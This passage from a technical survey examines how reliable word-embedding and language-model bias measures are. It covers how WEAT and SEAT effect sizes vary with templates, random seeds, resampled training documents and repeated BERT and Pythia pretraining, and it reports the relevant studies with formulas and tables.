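Using the same natural sentences for both groups would remove part of this difference. An analyst could take a comment about Emily, replace the name with Tanisha and compare the two vectors. In May and colleagues' engineer sentences, men's and women's names already appear in identical contexts. However, some of the new sentences would be odd, and the analyst would no longer measure how the names actually occur.

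The right collection to sample from depends on what the score is for. A company that screens job applications should sample applications, since it has little reason to care how its model represents names in Reddit comments. A researcher who wants to describe a model in general has no obvious choice, and would learn more from separate scores for several collections than from one score that mixes them. Similar scores across news, fiction and online comments would be much more convincing than a score based on 10,000 draws from any one of them.

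There is less evidence on recent embedding models. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's recruitment study, replacing job titles with full descriptions lowered d for one embedding model but not for the other. This suggests that the surrounding text can still affect newer models, some more than others. But the study doesn't test templates directly, because a description adds information about the job and a neutral template shouldn't.

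### Templates that score word probabilities

Some bias tests use a model's predictions instead of its vectors. BERT learned by filling in blanks, so a researcher can hide a word in a sentence and measure the probability the model assigns to "he" or "she" in its place. These tests don't directly measure the effect size d, but researchers have to make a similar choice of sentences.

Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used six templates to study gender and personality in seven models of this kind. Two examples are "my father is a cautious person" and "she is known for her cautious personality". Their score compares the probability of the gendered word when the trait is visible with its probability when the trait is hidden too:

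association = log( p(gendered word, trait visible) / p(gendered word, trait hidden) )

Even one template can produce sentences of very different quality. On the large version of BERT, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8 and "She is a concerned person" has one of 13.8. A higher number means the wording is less likely according to the model. Shrestha and colleagues weight each sentence by the inverse of its pseudo-perplexity, so the first sentence counts almost eight times as much as the second.

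They then fit a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the average difference between male and female words while allowing for differences between templates and between trait words. As a check, they applied it to data from two earlier studies, where positive scores favour men:

| Words tested | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations with equal numbers of men and women | 0.40 | 0.41 |
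| Occupations dominated by women | −1.18 | −0.83 |
| Occupations dominated by men | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 104 gender-neutral nouns | 0.35 | 0.40 |

All four scores kept their direction, and three hardly changed in size. This is evidence of stability, at least when researchers keep the original templates and change only the analysis. It is weaker evidence about new templates, and it concerns predictions rather than distances between vectors.

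Shrestha and colleagues' regression lets the general level of the scores differ between templates but assumes that the gap between male and female words is the same in all of them. To measure how much gender bias depends on the template, they would have to let the gap vary between templates and report how much it varies, just as CEAT's random-effects model allows the effect to vary from draw to draw.

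Delobelle and colleagues recommend tests based on probabilities because they don't require choosing a vector. But when Husse and Spitz used one such test, the log probability bias score, rare words had such low probabilities that the calculation sometimes failed, so they had to simplify the word lists. The score for flowers and insects was 0.41 with the most simplified lists and 0.09 with the full ones. The occupation score varied much less, at 0.99 and 0.95 respectively.

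## Retraining static word vectors

Static models such as GloVe and word2vec need no templates, but their scores still depend on the random seed. The seed sets the starting vectors in both methods. In word2vec, it also determines the random word pairs used in training as examples of words that don't belong together.

The scores also depend on the choice of training texts. Another reasonable collection of newspaper articles or court opinions would have produced different co-occurrence counts. Retraining with new random seeds can't measure this effect because every run uses the same documents, so researchers have to change the documents as well.

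### Thirty-two random seeds for each model

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained GloVe and SGNS on three text collections: the Reddit forums AskScience (158 million words) and AskHistorians (137 million), and a set of Wikipedia articles. They trained each of the six combinations of algorithm and collection 32 times, changing only the random seed, for a total of 192 models.

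They scored words on every model against 23 gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "uncles" and "aunts", one pair at a time. The three scoring rules were the association score s with a single word on each attribute list, RIPA, and the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean male minus the share that lean female. The target words were two lists of occupations, 230 adjectives, 10,000 common English words and the whole vocabulary of each collection.

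In measurement theory, a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results when something changes that shouldn't matter. Du and colleagues tested three kinds of reliability:

| Kind of reliability | What changes | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | The random seed | Intraclass correlation |
| Inter-rater consistency | The scoring rule | Intraclass correlation |
| Internal consistency | The word within a list, or the gendered pair | Cronbach's alpha |

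For the last two, they first averaged the scores over the 32 models so that noise from the random seed wouldn't be attributed to the scoring rules or the lists.

### The intraclass correlation

To test one word across random seeds, Du and colleagues made a table of its scores with a row for each gendered pair and a column for each seed. The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares the differences between rows with the noise in the table:

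ICC = (R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + k(C − E)/n)

Here n is the number of rows and k the number of columns. R measures how much the rows differ from one another, C does the same for the columns, and E measures the variation that neither explains. An invented example with three pairs and two seeds shows how it behaves:

| Gendered pair | Word 1, seed 1 | Word 1, seed 2 | Word 2, seed 1 | Word 2, seed 2 |
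|---|---|---|---|---|
| he, she | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| man, woman | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| father, mother | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

For word 1, R is 0.0042 and E is 0.0002. C is zero because both columns have the same mean, so the ICC is 0.94. For word 2, R and E are both 0.0002, so the ICC is zero.

Yet changing the seed disturbs both words' scores equally and leaves their means unchanged. Word 1 gets a high ICC because its three pairs give very different scores. A high ICC for a word therefore means that noise from the seed is small compared with the differences between gendered pairs. Zhang and colleagues found those differences to be large, which makes a high ICC easier to reach.

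Du and colleagues also calculated an ICC for each gendered pair, this time with the target words as rows. This ICC measures how consistent the differences between the words are across runs, which is closer to what WEAT depends on.

### Results across random seeds

Most words and most gendered pairs had an ICC above 0.6 with all three scoring rules. ICC values from 0.5 to 0.75 are usually considered moderate, values from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and values above 0.9 excellent.

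Very low ICCs were rare. In the SGNS models of Wikipedia, only one of the 10,000 common words (0.01%) had an ICC below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Du and colleagues advise analysts who need infrequent words to check how reliable those words are first. Singular pairs such as "boy" and "girl" were more reliable than their plurals.

### Consistency within lists and between scoring rules

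Cronbach's alpha measures whether the words on a list rise and fall together when the gendered pair changes. For t words it is

α = t/(t − 1) × (1 − sum of the words' variances / variance of their total)

Suppose "algebra" scores 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 with three gendered pairs, and "geometry" scores 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02. Each word's scores have a variance of 0.0016. Adding the two words' scores for each pair gives totals of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which have a variance of 0.0048. Cronbach's alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 0.0032/0.0048), or 0.67, slightly below the usual threshold of 0.7 for an acceptable value.

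Constant differences between words don't affect alpha. If "geometry" scored 0.20 lower with every pair, it would lean female each time while "algebra" leaned male, and alpha would still be 0.67. A list with an acceptable alpha can therefore still have a wide spread of scores, which lowers d.

Du and colleagues calculated alpha for six of the 2017 WEAT lists, and most values were at least 0.7. On Wikipedia, the family list was more consistent than the mathematics list. Alpha for the mathematics list was high on AskScience, but on AskHistorians it was low and varied widely with the training method and scoring rule. Perhaps people on a history forum seldom write about algebra, or they use words like "numbers" and "addition" in other senses.

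The 23 gendered pairs also had an acceptable alpha as a group. This can be true even though Zhang and colleagues found that such pairs often disagree, because alpha rises with the number of items. If 23 pairs have equal variances, an average correlation of only 0.09 between them is enough to reach 0.7. Averaging over many pairs can therefore give a steady score even when any two of them disagree about many words.

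The three scoring rules agreed poorly on most words, judging by the ICC. Their correlations were much higher: 0.92 between s and RIPA, 0.90 between s and the neighbour rule, and 0.84 between RIPA and the neighbour rule. Differences in scale may explain part of this gap. If one rule always gave five times the score of another, their correlation would be 1 but their ICC only 0.38. Du and colleagues say the rules should agree in "normalised magnitude" but don't describe how they normalised the scores. The low ICC is a good reason not to compare scores from different rules, but it is weaker evidence that the rules rank words differently.

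### What makes a word's score unreliable

Du and colleagues then used a multilevel regression to predict each word's ICC across random seeds. This kind of regression separates the effects of individual word properties from those of the training method and the collection. Together, these explained 52% of the variation. The last column below gives the loss of explained variation, in percentage points, when the regression omits a property:

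| Property | Standardised estimate | Loss if omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of the word's vector across seeds | 0.046 | 10.2 |
| Length of the vector | −0.012 | 4.6 |
| Frequency (logarithm) | 0.006 | 2.8 |
| Similarity to the nearest neighbour | −0.002 | 1.2 |
| Part of speech | varies | 0.9 |
| Scoring rule | varies | 0.4 |
| Number of meanings (logarithm) | −0.001 | 0.02 |

To measure the stability of a word's vector, they rotated one model to match another as closely as possible and took the cosine between the word's two vectors. As expected, stability predicts reliability best, since a word whose vector hardly moves will have similar cosines in every run. More frequent words were also more reliable, as were words with shorter vectors. Frequency is more useful in practice than stability because an analyst can check it before training.

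The training method explained 18% of the variation, and the collection explained only 1%. This doesn't show whether GloVe or SGNS is more reliable in general, because their settings also differed: GloVe used a window of 15 words and 15 passes through the data, while SGNS used a window of five words and five passes. On AskHistorians, SGNS models with fewer dimensions or fewer passes gave different values but the same overall pattern.

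### When stable word scores give a stable d

Du and colleagues scored words one at a time and did not calculate d, which can vary a lot even if every run puts the target words in the same order. With eight words in each target list and every X word scoring above every Y word, d can be anywhere from 0.52 to 2. If the two lists' scores overlap, d can also change sign without any change in the order.

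Stable distances between the scores give a stronger guarantee. If the scores in one run are exactly a constant plus a positive multiple of those in another, d is identical, because it ignores shifts and changes of scale. For anything less than perfect agreement, it helps that d is twice the correlation between the target words' scores and their list membership, coded as 1 for X and −1 for Y. (This holds for equally long lists and the population standard deviation.) If the scores in two runs correlate at ρ across the target words, and the first run gives an effect size of d, the second must give one between

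ρd − √((1 − ρ²)(4 − d²)) and ρd + √((1 − ρ²)(4 − d²))

as long as ρ is at least d/2. These are the limits for a first run with d = 1. The last column gives a rough estimate of the usual variation with eight words per list, on the assumption that retraining disturbs each target word independently.

| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Possible d in the second run | Estimated standard deviation of d across runs |
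|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.79 to 1.99 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 to 1.65 | 0.14 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 to 1.23 | 0.04 |

d can't change sign if it is above 2√(1 − ρ²), which is 0.87 when the correlation ρ is 0.9 and 0.28 when ρ is 0.99.

Independent errors partly cancel when d averages over a list, which is why the last column is much narrower than the possible range. Real errors are probably not fully independent, because all the target words are compared with the same attribute words. A different vector for "she" could shift every science word's association score in the same direction. Averaging would not reduce that shift, so it would change d unless the arts words' scores shifted equally.

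The ICCs for gendered pairs can't simply replace ρ in this formula. They come from long word lists, some of which include openly gendered jobs such as "actress" and "policeman". Such words increase the differences between rows, which raises the ICC. However, WEAT's longer attribute lists should reduce noise.

### How much d varies across random seeds

Brunet and colleagues measured the variation in d directly. They trained ten GloVe models with different random seeds on 29,344 Simple English Wikipedia articles (17 million words) and another ten on 1.4 million New York Times articles (976 million words).

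| Collection | Test | Mean d | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Wikipedia | Science, arts; male, female | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Simple Wikipedia | Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| New York Times | Science, arts; male, female | 1.14 | 0.12 |
| New York Times | Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.32 | 0.06 |

Three of the four scores would keep their sign in almost any run. For science and arts on the New York Times, most runs should give a d between about 0.9 and 1.4, so d is reliably positive, but its second decimal place means little. A difference of 0.2 between two models, each trained once, could easily be due to their random seeds.

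The instruments and weapons test on Simple Wikipedia, by contrast, would give a negative d in about three runs in ten if its scores follow a normal distribution. An analyst who trained only one model might report an effect in either direction, although it wasn't significant on this collection.

### Removing a few chosen documents

Brunet and colleagues investigated which documents produce these associations. Retraining GloVe 1.4 million times, leaving out a different article each time, would take far too long, so they estimated each article's effect. They subtracted the article's co-occurrence counts from the total, held the context vectors and offsets constant, calculated how the test words' vectors would shift, and recomputed d.

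Removing a single article from the New York Times corpus hardly changes the score. On the science and arts test, the largest estimated effects were 0.006, about half a percent of the effect size d and a twentieth of the standard deviation across seeds. Brunet and colleagues therefore removed the most influential articles in groups and retrained the model several times without them. The estimates predicted the new average scores with an r² of at least 0.985.

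These are the results for science and arts on Simple Wikipedia, converted from the percentage changes in the paper. The original mean was 0.96.

| Articles removed | d after removing articles that raise it | d after removing articles that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 1.26 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 1.46 |
| 100 | −0.45 | 1.71 |
| 300 | −0.83 | 1.76 |

Removing ten articles, about one in 3,000, lowered d by more than twice its standard deviation across seeds. Removing 100 reversed its sign. In the New York Times corpus, reversing the sign on the same test required removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the total. Removing the 10,000 articles that raised d most in GloVe also lowered the score in word2vec, a different training method, from 1.35 to 0.11.

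Removing documents at random had almost no effect. Only two of 36 random groups changed the score significantly, no more than chance would produce, and both were from Simple Wikipedia. Removing even 10,000 random New York Times articles made no significant difference. Choosing documents for their effect on d can reverse the score, but an ordinary gap in an archive would probably change it little.

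Rare words make such manipulation possible. Many of the most influential New York Times articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", because "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words on their lists. The article that raised d most was an obituary of a male astronomer, and one of those that lowered it most was about the pay and recognition of women in astronomy. The rarer a word was, the more its position changed when Brunet and colleagues removed the chosen articles (r² of 0.83 with the logarithm of frequency). "Astronomy" has the same weight as "science" in their eight-word list, so a few articles that use it can have a large effect on d.

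### Resampling small collections

Randomly removing 0.7% of a newspaper archive is a mild test. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, changed much more of the text and used small collections of the kind historians and social scientists study: two sections of the New York Times from 2000, two Reddit forums, and the opinions of two US federal appeals courts. The collections ranged from 3,666 to about 332,000 documents.

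They trained 50 models for each combination of collection, training method and setting. Their three settings separate randomness in training from dependence on the documents:

| Setting | Documents | What the variation includes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | All, in the same order | Randomness in training |
| Shuffled | All, in random order | The above, plus the order of the documents |
| Bootstrap | A random sample with replacement | The above, plus which documents are present |

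For 20 words per collection, they calculated the cosine similarity to every other word and the standard deviation of each similarity over the 50 models. Shuffling produced almost no more variation than the fixed setting. Bootstrap sampling consistently produced more for SGNS, GloVe and two methods based on matrix factorisation, though for one of these the increase was small. Each bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the documents on average. Training many models on a fixed small collection misses the variation that comes from changing the documents, so it can make the cosines look more certain than they are.

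In an extreme example from one court's opinions, Antoniak and Mimno list the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in seven SGNS models, each trained on its own bootstrap sample. No word appears in all seven lists. One list starts with "viability", "pregnancies" and "abortion", while another includes "incarceration", "visit" and "arrival". Researchers who each had only one of these models could draw convincing but different conclusions about how judges think of pregnancy.

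Results varied more with smaller collections and with resampling whole documents instead of single sentences. A court opinion may use a rare word dozens of times, so leaving out that opinion removes most of what the model could learn about the word. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over about 20 bootstrap samples.

They measured cosines and lists of neighbours, so their results don't show how much WEAT's effect size, d, would vary. WEAT averages over many cosines, so d should be steadier than a list of ten neighbours. A bootstrap for WEAT would be simple and would involve training 20 models on resampled documents, calculating d for each, and reporting the spread.

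Whether an analyst needs to retrain the vectors depends on the claim. Someone testing a particular file of vectors that a company already uses can calculate the effect size d exactly without retraining. A claim about what GloVe learns from a given archive requires training with several random seeds. For a claim about how judges write in general, the analyst should also resample the documents, because the archive is only a sample of judges' writing.

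### Uncertainty from sparse counts

Rare words have noisy vectors even when the collection is fixed. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, estimate this uncertainty for GloVe without retraining it. If the context vectors and offsets stay fixed, a word's vector can be found by weighted regression on its co-occurrence counts. The errors in that regression give a range of plausible vectors, which is wider for rare words. An analyst can draw vectors from that range many times and recalculate d each time.

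This range can be wider or narrower than the variation from a document bootstrap. A rare word that many documents use in the same way has similar counts in every bootstrap sample, but too few to determine its vector precisely. A word that is very common in two or three documents has plenty of data when a bootstrap sample includes those documents, but its counts fall sharply when the sample omits them.

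Vallebueno and colleagues applied the method to three WEAT tests on a collection of 20th-century American English. The career and family test had the highest d. Its score was significantly higher than the score for mathematics and arts (p < 0.001) but not significantly higher than the score for science and arts (p = 0.11), so d alone is not enough to rank all three.

The method also lets analysts keep rare names in their lists. On the same collection, a simpler cosine score linked Asian surnames with words for outsiders more strongly when the list contained only the most frequent surnames. Vallebueno and colleagues think this is because many of those surnames belong to historical figures such as Mao. Because the method estimates uncertainty for each name, they could include the rarer surnames and account for the limited data in the interval.

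The method works only for words with more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. In a New York Times archive, 36% of words met this condition with 300-dimensional vectors and 96% with 50-dimensional vectors. The method's intervals also leave out uncertainty in the context vectors and from the choice of documents, so they can't replace a bootstrap.

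## Retraining BERT with different random seeds

Training BERT takes much longer than training GloVe on a newspaper archive. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) report in *The MultiBERTs* that one run of the base version took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Most researchers therefore download the copy Google released and report its scores as facts about BERT in general. The seven models that May and colleagues scored with SEAT differ in design, training text and random seed, so their results can't show which of these made the scores differ.

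BERT's random seed affects pretraining, the long general training on books and Wikipedia. Many studies then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a specific task, using a separate random seed. Researchers usually run SEAT on BERT without fine-tuning it, in which case only the pretraining seed can affect the scores.

### Ten models that differ only in seed

Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021), in *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, compared SEAT scores from five BERT-base and five BERT-large models that differed, within each size, only in random seed. Effect sizes fell on both sides of zero, and results that were significant at 0.01 in one model were not significant in another. Accuracy on ordinary tasks varied little. On SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the base models scored 91.2% with a variation of 0.3 points.

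A result can lose its significance without much change in d. With 48 sentences in each target list (eight names in six templates), d has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at 0.01 in a one-sided permutation test. If two models scored 0.50 and 0.45, only the first result would be significant. A change of sign is more serious, especially when both scores are far from zero. Scores of 0.8 and −0.8 would support opposite conclusions, whereas 0.05 and −0.05 show no clear association in either model.

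### Why equal accuracy doesn't fix the cosines

Aribandi and colleagues attribute the variation to BERT's training objective, which rewards assigning high probabilities to the right words but does not directly control the direction of its vectors. A small example shows how two models can make identical predictions but produce different association scores.

Suppose a model predicts words from the dot product of an internal vector and an output vector. In model 1, the internal vectors have two numbers each. Model 2 is the same except that the first number of every internal vector is tripled, and the first number of every output vector is divided by three to compensate.

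| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target word w | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Attribute word a | (4, 1) | (12, 1) |
| Attribute word b | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| An output vector u | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Dot products of w, a and b with u | 5, 14, 9 | 5, 14, 9 |
| cos(w, a) | 0.857 | 0.972 |
| cos(w, b) | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Association score s(w) | −0.037 | 0.077 |

All the dot products are the same, so both models predict every word with the same probability. But w is closer to b in model 1 and closer to a in model 2. BERT's actual output layer has extra steps between the internal vector and the prediction, so training has even more ways to reach the same predictions with different vectors. Fine-tuning for a task such as SST-2 wouldn't reveal the difference either, because it can adjust its weights to suit the scale of each direction, whereas SEAT uses the cosines without adjustment.

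The choice of vector probably matters too. SEAT on BERT normally uses the vector of the opening marker, which the original training procedure used only to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first. Many different directions could encode the answer equally well. A word's own vector is more closely tied to predicting words, so using word vectors instead of sentence vectors might make scores steadier across seeds. The switch did make scores steadier across templates in Delobelle and colleagues' experiment. However, stretching a direction also changes the cosines between word vectors, so the switch can't remove the problem entirely.

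### Stereotypes after pretraining and fine-tuning

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found similar instability in model behavior. They use "underspecification" to mean that many different models fit the training task equally well, so which one a training run produces depends on chance.

They pretrained five BERT-large models with different seeds. They fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning and 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. For every profession, they measured how much a model's answer changed when the sentence mentioned a man instead of a woman. They correlated these differences with the proportion of women in each profession in US labour statistics. A higher correlation means the model relies more on gender.

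| | Sentence similarity | Pronoun resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Range of gender correlations over 100 models | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rank correlation between accuracy and gender correlation | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| F statistic for the pretraining seed | 9.66 | 7.91 |

Earlier work on pronoun resolution found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55 across systems of quite different designs, and changing only the seeds produced a range about as wide. Accuracy also did not predict well how strongly a model relied on gender, so choosing the most accurate model would not reliably select a more or less stereotyped one.

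The F statistic compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation between fine-tunings of the same pretrained model, and would be near 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. With 20 fine-tunings per model, values of 9.66 and 7.91 imply that the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% and 26% of the variance in gender correlation, and fine-tuning accounts for the rest. Even models with the same pretraining differed in the stereotypes they showed, with some treating "man" and "nurse" as contradictory and others not.

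D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on StereoSet, a set of sentences with blanks that a model can fill with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or a meaningless option. The models' overall scores, which combine language ability with avoidance of stereotypes, differed by up to 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which included versions of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, differed by less. Among the five models, the stereotype part of the score varied more than the part that measures whether a model avoids meaningless options.

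Scores for single categories, such as race or religion, also varied more than overall scores. The paper interprets this as a sign that models with similar overall scores can encode different stereotypes. That may be true, but each category has fewer test sentences than the full set, and scores based on fewer sentences vary more anyway.

These measures are based on predictions or a fine-tuned model's answers rather than on association tests, and a model's association scores could be more or less stable than either. But the measures do show that the seed affects the model's behaviour, which rules out the reassuring view of the SEAT results that it changes only the geometry of the vectors.

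### The MultiBERTs

Sellam and colleagues trained BERT-base 25 times with different starting weights and data orders, and released all 25 models so that anyone can compare training runs without paying for them. They also released 28 copies saved during training from each of five runs, which makes 165 sets of weights in total.

The 25 models differ from the original BERT in more than their random seeds. They trained for two million steps instead of one million, on a newer copy of the text, and with long passages from the start. On most ordinary tasks, the original model's scores fell within the range of the new ones. But the original beat all 25 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, and did worse than all 25 at answering questions about a passage. If its SEAT scores were also unusual, the seed would be only one possible reason.

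The release includes a statistical method called the multibootstrap. Ordinary significance tests on a single model treat its test items as a sample but ignore the fact that the model is also one of many that training could have produced. The multibootstrap resamples both:

1. Draw as many training runs as there are in the study, at random with replacement.
2. Draw as many test items as there are in the test, also with replacement.
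3. Calculate the score of each drawn run on the drawn items, and average over the runs.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the averages as a measure of uncertainty.

To compare two training procedures, the analyst draws runs in each round and computes the difference between the two groups' averages. If each model in one group started from a model in the other, the analyst uses the same drawn runs for both groups, so differences between seeds largely cancel. If the groups are unrelated, the analyst draws runs separately for each.

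### Pronoun resolution in the MultiBERTs

Sellam and colleagues illustrate the method with Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations that measures pronoun resolution rather than embedding association. They kept each BERT model fixed and trained five small classifiers on top of it to decide whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between the classifier's gender preference for each occupation and US labour statistics.

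Accuracy was similar across the pretraining runs, at 62.6% with a variation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlations ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range comes from training the classifiers. To separate this from the effect of pretraining, Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each BERT model and got 0.45 ± 0.11 across the 25 runs. They then drew random groups of five scores, regardless of which model each came from. Those groups averaged 0.45 ± 0.05, the variation expected if pretraining seeds made no difference.

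The variance of the real averages is therefore nearly five times that of the random groups (0.0121 against 0.0025). If all the variation came from pretraining, the expected ratio would be five, because averaging five scores from the same model would not reduce the variance. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the pretraining seed accounts for at least two-thirds of the variance in single scores.

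That share is much larger than the 26% implied by the earlier pronoun experiment. Fixing the BERT weights is a likely reason, because fine-tuning can add more variation of its own when it can change the whole model. SEAT involves no further training, so in this respect it is closer to the design with fixed weights.

A follow-up on five of the BERT models, using 25 classifiers per model, supports the conclusion but also shows the risk of relying on a few runs. Four models that had looked different with five classifiers each had more similar results with 25. The fifth still differed, with a mean correlation of 0.571 compared with 0.368 for one of the others (p = 0.009).

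The case study also tested whether randomly swapping male and female pronouns in the training text reduces bias. Training each model further on the altered text lowered the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261. The ranges before and after overlapped, but comparing each model with its own earlier version showed a clear improvement (p = 0.001).

Training 25 new models entirely on altered text lowered the average a little further, from 0.256 to 0.192. Whether that further reduction looks real depends on what the analyst resamples:

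| What the analyst resamples | p for the further reduction |
|---|---|
| Training runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Training runs and occupations | 0.132 |

The 60 occupations are a sample, just as the training runs are, and the difference could disappear with other occupations. An analyst who resampled only the training runs would leave out this uncertainty and report a clear improvement.

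### Using the multibootstrap for an association test

For WEAT or SEAT, the analyst could make a table of association scores with a row for each target word and a column for each training run. In each round, the analyst would draw columns at random, draw rows separately from target sets X and Y, calculate the effect size d for every drawn column and average the results. Drawing the attribute words as well would include uncertainty from those lists, but the analyst would then have to recalculate the association scores each round.

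The proof behind the method covers scores that are simple averages over test items, and d is not such an average. Sellam and colleagues conjecture that the method also works for many other scores, and they apply it to a correlation. Since d is twice a correlation when the target lists are equally long, it should behave similarly with enough words. Eight words per list may be too few, because a random draw of eight with replacement contains only about five different words on average, and the repetitions reduce the spread within a list, which tends to raise d.

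The multibootstrap also describes the average over training runs, which can be much more certain than the score of the next model. If d had a standard deviation of 0.2 across runs, the average of 25 runs would have a standard error of 0.04 from the seeds alone, but the score of a single new model would still have a standard deviation of 0.2. A useful report would give both figures.

A brief literature search in October 2026 found no study that runs SEAT or CEAT on the MultiBERTs, though one may exist. The models are public and the tests need no further training, so the experiment would take little compute.

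### Profession scores from five runs

The closest available evidence on individual words is Tang and Jiang's (2022) *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*. They tested the five MultiBERTs runs with saved intermediate copies on sentences such as "[blank] is a nurse" for 923 professions. The score for a profession is the probability of "he" in the blank divided by the probability of "she". This score is based on predictions in a template, so it doesn't use cosines.

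For each run, they averaged each profession's scores over the copies from the second half of training, which should remove much of the short-term fluctuation. They then correlated the 923 averages between each pair of runs. The correlations were around 0.60, and all were above 0.40. The professions that lean male are broadly the same across runs, but a single run's score for a particular profession is unreliable.

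If the differences between runs are independent, a correlation of 0.60 between single runs would rise to about 0.88 between averages of five runs. For a d calculated from scores that correlate at only 0.60, the limits given earlier allow a d of 1 to change sign in the next run, although most changes should be much smaller.

Word lists chosen for a stereotype test might give more consistent scores. Most of the 923 professions have no strong stereotype, so their scores are close together and retraining can easily reorder them. Comparing nurses and secretaries with mechanics and carpenters involves larger differences. The correlation is also hard to interpret because it uses plain ratios. A profession for which "he" is four times as likely as "she" scores 4, while one for which "she" is four times as likely scores 0.25, so a few strongly male professions can dominate the result. Logarithms of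 the ratios would treat both directions equally.

Tang and Jiang found that scores kept changing within a run even after the training loss had levelled off. In RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the standard deviation of a profession's score across copies of the model from later in the run was between 21% and 95% of its mean. The step at which training stops can therefore also change a score, even if the model has stopped improving noticeably.

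More common professions did not clearly fluctuate less than rare ones. The correlation between a profession's frequency and its fluctuation was below 0.20 in absolute value for both BERT and RoBERTa. In static models, frequent words had more reliable scores. Perhaps BERT learns about rare professions from the words and sentence patterns they share with common ones. However, the two findings are not directly comparable, because one concerns changes within a run and the other concerns differences between runs.

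### Newer models and PolyPythias

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended repeated pretraining to models that generate text from left to right. They trained five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with nine new seeds each. Together with the original runs, this gives ten runs per size and about 7,000 saved copies.

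General ability was mostly stable. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size. Both trained models with 410 million parameters and had sudden jumps in training loss. Individual answers were less stable than average accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds settled at a kappa of about 0.5.

The three gender measures in the study use the models' predictions. Models of all sizes began to favour male words at about the same stage of training, between steps 100 and 1,000, but their bias scores varied widely across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that small or poorly written benchmarks cause this variation, and that the models' actual biases may differ less. This is plausible, but they don't test it. The models are all tested on the same questions, so their scores differ only if their answers do, but on a small benchmark a few different answers can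 change the total score substantially.

The study also reports that internal representations stay similar across seeds, but this is weak evidence that association scores, which are computed from cosines, are stable too. The study tests similarity by training simple classifiers, called probes, to predict parts of speech, names, sentiment and other properties from a model's vectors. A probe learns a weight for each number in a vector, so it can compensate if one direction is three times longer in another run. In the two-model example above, probes could work equally well on both models even though s(w) changed sign.

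Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied the seed during fine-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two larger models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with three seeds each and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as answering the same question differently when it is reworded. The biases varied somewhat with the seed, but more with the choice of pretrained model. The models differ in design and training text, so the result doesn't show how much the pretraining seed contributes. It suggests, though, that repeating only the fine-tuning would miss a large part of the possible variation.

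### Is BERT less stable than static vectors?

Three of the four GloVe scores would almost always keep their sign, so the sign changes in BERT look worse by comparison. The fourth GloVe score, from the instruments and weapons test on Simple Wikipedia, changes sign easily because its average is close to zero. SEAT scores on BERT are often small too, so they could change sign more often than most GloVe scores even if the seed changed them by no more than it changes GloVe scores.

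A fair comparison would train both kinds of model on the same text, use the same words and report the standard deviation of d. None of the studies above does this. There are still reasons to expect more variation from BERT, some better supported than others.

The argument that training fixes predictions but not directions applies to GloVe too, at least at first sight. GloVe fits the dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so stretching one set and shrinking the other would leave its fit unchanged. What limits this freedom is probably the way training proceeds. Let the rows of W be the word vectors and the rows of U the context vectors. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps

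WᵀW − UᵀU

constant throughout training. If both sets of vectors start close to zero, this difference stays close to zero. Two runs that end with the same dot products can then differ only by a rotation, which doesn't affect cosines. GloVe's actual training follows this rule only approximately, but it gives static vectors a constraint that BERT's many layers don't have in the same form.

Another possible explanation is anisotropy. If the seed affects which few directions dominate BERT's cosines, or how strongly they do so, many association scores could change together. This fits well with the argument about stretching, which also concerns the relative scale of directions.

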